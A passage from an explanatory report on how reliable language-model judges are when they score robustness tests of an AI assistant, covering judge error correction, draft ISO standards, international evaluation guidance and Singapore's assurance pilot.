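The tester then pulls every score towards a central value, multiplying its distance from that value by a factor *α*, and adds a small amount of random noise to each score. The guarantee is that the adjusted lists, *M*(*D*) and *M*(*D*′), differ by more than a tolerance *τ* with probability at most *δ*.

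The proof splits the difference between the two lists into a part caused by the bias and a part caused by the noise. It limits the chance that each part is large, and the two chances add up to *δ*. If each part gets half of *δ*, the method requires

*α* × Δ × √(2/*δ*) < *τ*.

With Δ = 0.2, *δ* = 0.01 and *τ* = 0.5, *α* has to be below about 0.18. If the shop chooses *α* = 0.1, two answers that scored 8 and 4 end up only 0.4 points apart before the noise is added. For 500 answers, the noise can then have a standard deviation of at most about 0.006 points.

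The method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data in which noise hides the effect of a change, so more noise gives more protection. In this theorem, however, noise makes the two lists differ more, so the formula sets a maximum amount of noise and no minimum. The shrinking, not the noise, lets a judge meet the condition, and with enough shrinking any judge can, however biased it is.

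The guarantee also doesn't limit how many pass-or-fail verdicts change. Suppose the cut-off is 7.5 and a change of layout lowers a score from 8 to 7. If the shop shrinks the scores and the cut-off in the same way, the two scores move closer together but stay on opposite sides of the cut-off. Apart from the effect of the noise, the verdict still changes.

The guarantee does not mean that any score is right, either. A judge that gives every answer a 7 has a Δ of 0 and meets the condition for every tolerance. Feuer and colleagues say they make no claims about absolute accuracy. The theorem applies only to the batch and the kinds of change that the tester measured, plus any other kinds whose effect is no larger. The guarantee can fail if an unmeasured bias has a larger effect, or if the tester underestimates Δ by using too few altered batches.

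In tests with four judges on a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The correlation indicates how much of a judge's original ranking is preserved, including its mistakes. The tolerance used in these tests is unclear because Feuer and colleagues give it as 0.5 in the abstract and 0.05 in the description of the experiments.

### Proofs that rely on another neural network

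Formal verification can prove that a neural network has a certain property for every possible input, but only if someone can write the property as a formula. Nobody can do this for "the car must slow down at a stop sign", because it would mean describing every possible picture of a stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, suggest training a second network to recognise stop signs and using it in the formula:

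if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".

Here *x* is the camera image, *f* is the network that controls the car, and *g* is the specification network that detects stop signs. A verification program translates both networks into one formula and searches for an image that makes *g* output "yes" while *f* does not slow the car. If no such image exists, the property holds for every image.

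The proof is only as useful as *g*. If *g* misses signs that are partly covered in snow, the car can drive past them without violating the property. If *g* never outputs "yes", every car satisfies the property. A proof that the shop's judge passes the assistant's answer for every possible swap of two letters would have the same weakness. If the judge overlooks missing receipts, the assistant could omit the receipt every time and the proof would still be valid.

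Xie and colleagues advise training *g* on different data from *f*, and preferably giving it a different design, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. An outside body could test one network thoroughly and let many companies use it, but somebody would still have to check it against labelled images.

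The shop also could not realistically obtain a proof of this kind. Xie and colleagues tested their method on networks with one to three hidden layers and 5 to 35 neurons per layer, which processed very small images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Language models have billions of parameters. But the approach separates what the proof establishes from what the tester still has to take on trust, a distinction that ordinary robustness reports often leave unclear.

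### When the judge changes

Evidence about a judge applies only to the version the tester checked. Suppose the shop tests its assistant in January with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. By June the assistant has got worse, and the shop has switched to a better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98.

| | True failure rate | Old judge reports | New judge reports |
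|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| June | 6% | 9.5% | 7.3% |

The shop recorded a failure rate of 8.0% in January and 7.3% in June, so the assistant seems to have improved. Its actual failure rate rose by half, but a better judge hid the increase. Terragni recommends rerunning robustness tests whenever the model or prompt changes and watching for drift in the failure rate. This is good advice, but it works only if the shop keeps the same judge or measures the effect of replacing it.

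When a score changes after someone replaces the judge, the new judge may be more accurate or just biased differently, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Yang and colleagues call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of labelled judgments. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions that they tested for significance showed a reliable improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the MiniMax updates did, so a newer version is not automatically a better judge.

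Two judges that are each right on 85% of pairs can disagree on up to 30% of them, because their mistakes may fall on different pairs. Updating a judge can therefore change which answers fail even if its accuracy stays the same.

The software around the judge can also affect the results. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, measured accuracy rose by as much as 32 points when pairs of judges debated their verdicts. But the program counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A, and the researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

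The shop should save its answer pairs, prompts and the judge's full replies. When it changes the judge, it can run the new one on the January pairs. Any difference in the reported rate then comes from the judge (or from random variation between runs), because the answers are the same. The staff can find out which judge is more accurate by reading the pairs on which the two disagree. They also need to label some of the pairs on which the judges agree, because both may have missed the same failures.

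### Instruments and human raters

A natural reply to the regress is that nobody has a perfect standard for thermometers or human examiners either. Engineers check a thermometer against melting ice and other instruments, estimate its error, and then use it. Schools check examiners by having a second person mark some essays. If imperfect checks can justify a temperature reading or a grade, they can justify a robustness verdict too.

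This reply refutes the strong conclusion, but it doesn't show that judges are as trustworthy as thermometers. A thermometer that is accurate at 0 and 100 degrees will probably be accurate at 50, because its error changes smoothly with temperature and engineers understand why. Nothing similar links a judge's errors on clean questions to its errors on misspelt ones. Engineers can also compare thermometers that work on different physical principles, whereas judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A judge may also resemble the assistant closely enough to share its misunderstandings, a problem that doesn't arise between a thermometer and the water it measures.

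Human raters are a closer comparison, since they also make mistakes, favour certain styles and change their criteria as they work. Their agreement with each other isn't a perfect standard either. On one set of judgments in Yang and colleagues' study, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with people, compared with 0.92 between people. On another, the judge's kappa with people was 0.62, higher than the 0.56 between people.

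But people seem to make more independent mistakes than models do. Kohli found 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human raters and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine judges. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct label was the choice of a human majority, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as the right answer.

Some people also decide what the requirement is, which no thermometer or judge does. The shop decides whether a customer needs a receipt, so when its manager says that an acceptable answer must mention the receipt, no further oracle is needed to confirm the rule. The manager can still misread an answer, but colleagues can catch that, and a dated rubric can deal with later changes to the rule. Not every requirement can be settled this way. If the assistant gave advice on medicines, its owner could decide how polite the answers should be, but not which dose is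 safe.

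## What draft standards and official guidance require of a judge

The shop's manager can decide what counts as an acceptable answer, but a business partner or a second testing laboratory may want evidence that the shop followed recognised rules. The closest thing to such rules is a draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers the perturbations, the test data and the threshold in some detail but sets no requirement for whatever decides whether an answer passes. Government guidance on automated testing partly addresses this omission, but it doesn't cover the attack tests on which judges have done especially badly.

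### The draft standard on statistical robustness tests

ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods, in which a tester runs a neural network on many inputs and measures how often or how badly it fails. The draft dates from December 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed the members' vote on it as closed, but the text can still change before publication.

The tester first has to document the system's intended domain of use and the perturbations it should withstand. Where the chosen method needs it, the tester also specifies how the system should respond. ISO describes several kinds of expected behaviour, including:

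- stability, which means that the output does not change under the perturbation
- sensitivity, which means that the output stays within a certain neighbourhood of the original one (unrelated to a judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it finds)
- relevance, which concerns whether an output is acceptable in view of how the parts of the input influenced it.

Stability and sensitivity work well for labels and numbers. A sentiment classifier is stable if a typo leaves the label "positive" unchanged, and a sensitivity test can require a temperature forecast to stay within two degrees of the original. The shop's assistant would fail a literal stability test if it reworded its reply at all. Sensitivity allows some variation, but the tester has to define which sentences count as close to the original. Measured by word overlap, the reply that omits the receipt was closer to the original than a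 complete rewording was.

The relevance criterion relies on interpretability techniques, which estimate how much each part of an input affected the output. They might show that "20 days" affected the assistant's answer and the typo did not. That would be reassuring, but the shop still would not know whether the answer has to mention the receipt. ISO also warns that people interpret these results subjectively, one input at a time, and that generalising from them amplifies the interpreter's bias.

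The method closest to the shop's typo test is what ISO calls targeted assessment. The tester calculates the percentage of test instances that fail, and the system counts as robust if this "measured failure rate" is below a threshold. The threshold has to be fixed in advance and justified by the task, the use case and existing good practice.

The rule applies to the measured rate, without correcting for the evaluator's errors or requiring a margin of error. The shop's judge reported 8% when the true rate was 4%, so the assistant would fail a 5% threshold that it actually meets.

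The draft requires testers to describe any tool, algorithm or automated process they use to select, generate or transform the data. This covers the program that swaps letters in the shop's questions, but not the judge that reads the answers. ISO mentions that another AI system may help to create the perturbations, but not that one may score the results.

The requirements for periodic re-evaluation have the same gap. The tester has to repeat the original assessment and document how the network and its domain have changed. The tester doesn't have to document whether the judge has changed, even though a new judge can hide a decline in the assistant.

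ISO also says that metamorphic methods need no annotated data. This is true for a classifier, but with free text the shop needs staff to label some of the answer pairs, because otherwise it can't know how often the judge is wrong.

Labelling can grow quickly, because ISO asks testers to assess perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. Typos, paraphrases and translation can be tested singly, in three different pairs and all together, which makes seven cases. If all seven are worth testing and the judge's error rates differ between them, 200 labels for each would come to 1,400.

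### Measuring a drop in performance instead

A second method in the draft measures performance under normal and unusual conditions and compares the drop with a threshold. With this method, the shop could have the judge check every answer against the returns policy, then subtract the failure rate on clean questions from the rate on misspelt ones.

This makes the result less vulnerable to false alarms if the judge makes them equally often on both kinds of answer. The false alarms then cancel, but the measured drop is still smaller than the true drop. Like any measured change in the failure rate, it equals the true change multiplied by *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The table assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 throughout and true failure rates of 1% and 4%.

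| | Clean questions | Misspelt questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Judge with a specificity of 0.95 on both | 5.75% | 8% | 2.25 points |
| Judge whose specificity falls to 0.90 on misspelt questions | 5.75% | 12.8% | 7.05 points |

With a limit of 2.5 points, the assistant should miss the target, but the judge in the second row would pass it. In the third row, more than half of the reported drop comes from the judge. So measuring a drop improves on counting failures directly only if the shop has checked the judge on both kinds of answer.

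For this method, ISO requires metrics that suit the task and refers testers of language systems to another draft, ISO/IEC 23282. It gives no such reference for the method that counts failed tests.

### Formal methods need the answer to be specified first

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the previous part of the series, covers formal methods, which aim to prove a robustness property instead of estimating how often it fails. ISO (2023) has published it as a full standard.

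In a note in the newer draft, ISO says that a formal method can't start until someone has specified the expected response in detail, but some statistical methods can. Their data can capture the expectation implicitly, as labelled photographs of stop signs do.

A set of customer questions does not show what a good answer is in the same way. A shop that uses a judge therefore needs something close to the advance specification that formal methods require, though this can be a rubric in plain language. The rubric would fit naturally under the draft's provision for documenting expected behaviour, but the draft requires that documentation only where the chosen method needs such detail.

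### Two further standards for language systems

ISO/IEC 23282, also a draft, covers how to measure the accuracy of language systems. The German standards body DIN (2026) published a German and English edition of the draft in September. StandICT.eu's summary of its scope, *ISO/IEC DIS 23282*, mentions guidance on choosing and interpreting evaluation methods, as well as requirements for implementing the metrics and for the technical resources for an evaluation.

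The table of contents in DIN's edition has sections on question answering, summarisation and several kinds of text generation. For generated text, it lists word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, and two metrics that use neural networks, BERTScore and COMET. BERTScore compares the words of two texts by their learned representations, and COMET predicts how people would rate a translation. There are also broader sections on "learned metrics" and on protocols for human evaluation.

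The draft thus already accepts a neural network as a scorer, but no heading names language models that follow a written instruction, as a judge does. A laboratory can identify COMET by name and version because it gives a score on a fixed scale for a fixed purpose, but a judge's behaviour also depends on the prompt, the rubric, the answer order and the rule for reading its reply.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is the standard most likely to deal with judges directly. It covers assessing the quality of systems that take a text prompt and return text. According to ISO, it will build on ISO/IEC 23282 and include requirements and guidance on methods such as red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system), on interpreting results and on documentation. In June 2026 it was still at an early stage, registered as a new project with a working-group draft, so a shop that wants to test its assistant now will have to do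 so without it.

### The international network's guidance

Government bodies have been quicker to give advice on judges. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, released the guide to automated evaluation that recommends judges for their scale and consistency. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), calls it the Network's first best-practice document.

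The guide treats automatic grading as a choice that evaluators have to justify, since it can tempt them to measure whatever a machine can score easily. A shop might test whether answers contain "30 days" because a program can check that, and neglect whether customers would understand the conditions. Where no program can verify the answers, the Network accepts judges with detailed rubrics and gives this advice:

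- Validate the judge against human judgments on a representative sample.
- Consider several judges or several rubrics, and calculate how far they agree.
- Consider prediction-powered inference.
- Check the grader for bias and calibration.
- Keep the judge's logs as well as those of the system under test.

The first item is the most important and the vaguest, because the guide gives no sample size or minimum agreement. At a failure rate of 4%, a representative sample of 200 pairs would contain only about eight failures, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity usefully. The sample is good for estimating false alarms and for prediction-powered inference, but the shop needs extra failures from elsewhere to estimate how many the judge misses.

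Using several judges, as the guide advises, helps less than one might expect because judges share many of their mistakes. The guide also has no specific instruction to swap the order of the answers, a step that a general check for bias could easily omit.

The guide's advice on rubrics fits the evidence well. It accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, as participants in the EvalGen study did, and asks them to record each change, its reason and its effect. It also asks them to make these changes on data kept out of the final results. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but notes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. With 200 labelled pairs, this split would leave the shop 40 to 60 for checking the finished judge, with perhaps two real failures among them. The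 shop would do better to tune on a small batch and save most of its labelled pairs for the check.

The guide deals mainly with capability tests and excludes red-team testing, even when automated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found near-chance verdicts on outputs from such testing, so the guide omits a setting where judges make some of their worst errors. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, which leaves open how reliable a judge must be before its failure rate can support a pass.

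Much of the guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft appeared for public comment in January 2026, and its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It focuses on capabilities, but many of its practices also apply to robustness. The Network refers evaluators to it for more detail on scoring, and in July still listed it as an initial public draft. In November, NIST also published a draft on how far AI increases what people can do, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

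All of this guidance is voluntary. The Network points out one stronger requirement, in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that model evaluations demonstrate reproducibility. It does not explain how to reproduce a judge's verdict.

### What testers did in Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how testing firms handled judges in practice. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025. It brought together 17 organisations that had built applications on language models and 16 firms that test such applications. Inaccuracy, which included a lack of robustness, was a priority risk for 15 of the 17 applications.

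Judges and human reviewers were the two most common ways to assess the results. The text of the foundation's report lists 14 applications that used judges and 13 that used human reviewers, but its table reverses these numbers. Most testers who used judges also had people calibrate the judges extensively. The foundation recommends this calibration, careful prompts and continued monitoring for "silent failures", which are errors that nobody notices.

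The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of what testers do, but not of how accurate their judges were. One application, at Changi General Hospital, summarised medical reports. A standard metric might give every fact in a report equal weight, but a wrong number of polyps can make a summary useless even if the rest is good. The receipt matters in the same way in the lamp answers. The hospital's tester also extracted the key facts and used ordinary programs to compare them with the correct ones and to follow the medical guideline's decision tree, so the test depended less on a judge.

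In another loose use of the word "robustness", the metric for an application that drafted emails to a bank's clients was the similarity between drafts generated from the same input. This measures consistency between runs, but a system could produce nearly identical emails every time and still go wrong when a name is misspelt.

One contributor to the report, from the consulting firm PwC, warned that a judge might favour an application built on the same model family, but had not observed this in the firm's own assessments. This is at most mildly reassuring, because self-preference is hard to separate from quality.

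Participants wanted standards under which "same system, two testers = same outcome". But some were reluctant to reveal much about their testing methods, which makes this harder to achieve.

### What another laboratory would need to know

Even published papers often omit details of their evaluations. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored twelve well-known papers on how fully they described their evaluations, where 1 meant full disclosure. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. When two papers report different results for the same model and benchmark, readers often can't tell whether the cause was the settings, the choice of test items or the version of the evaluator. One person did all the scoring, so the exact averages are provisional.

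The table below lists what the shop would have to report. Items marked "Evidence" are not requested in the draft standard or the Network's guide, but studies of judges have shown that they affect the verdict.

| Item in the test report | Where it comes from | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of use, perturbations and the program that made them | ISO | The second laboratory tests milder or harsher typos |
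| Threshold and its justification, fixed in advance | ISO | The tester fits the limit to the result |
| Assistant's version, provider and settings | Network | A different provider serves the model differently |
| All questions and answers, and the judge's full replies | Network | Nobody can rerun the judge on the same answers |
| Judge's version, settings, prompt and rubric | Network | A change of judge looks like a change in the assistant |
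| Changes to the rubric, and the data behind them | Network | Early and late labels follow different criteria |
| Number of runs per pair and how the tester combined them | Network | Random variation decides close cases |
| Answer order, and the treatment of ties, conflicts, refusals and unreadable replies | Evidence | Position bias turns failures into passes |
| How the tester chose the pairs that people labelled | Network asks for a representative sample | The judge looks better on easy cases |
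| How the tester combined labels when people disagreed | Evidence | A majority label hides an ambiguous requirement |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity for each perturbation, with counts | Evidence | Error rates from clean questions distort the correction |
| Failure rate before and after correction, with margins of error | Network asks for the margins, evidence for both rates | Readers can't separate the judge's errors from the assistant's |
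| Whether the judge and the assistant share a model family or training answers | Evidence | Leniency towards related models hides failures |

The item on combining labels follows from work by Guerdan and colleagues on answers for which more than one verdict is reasonable. The Network's guide lists their study in its bibliography but has no matching rule on what to report.

With the saved answers and the full description of the judge, a second laboratory could check the verdicts directly. It should expect a few differences, since the Network notes that a model's outputs can vary even with the randomness set to zero. Repeating the whole test with new questions is a harder check, and requiring the "same outcome" there would be unreasonable. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 4%, the threshold is 5%, and both laboratories use 500 new pairs and a judge that makes no mistakes. Each laboratory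 has about a 15% chance of finding 25 or more failures and failing the assistant, so the two would reach opposite verdicts about a quarter of the time. They should therefore compare their failure rates and margins of error before concluding that either made a mistake.
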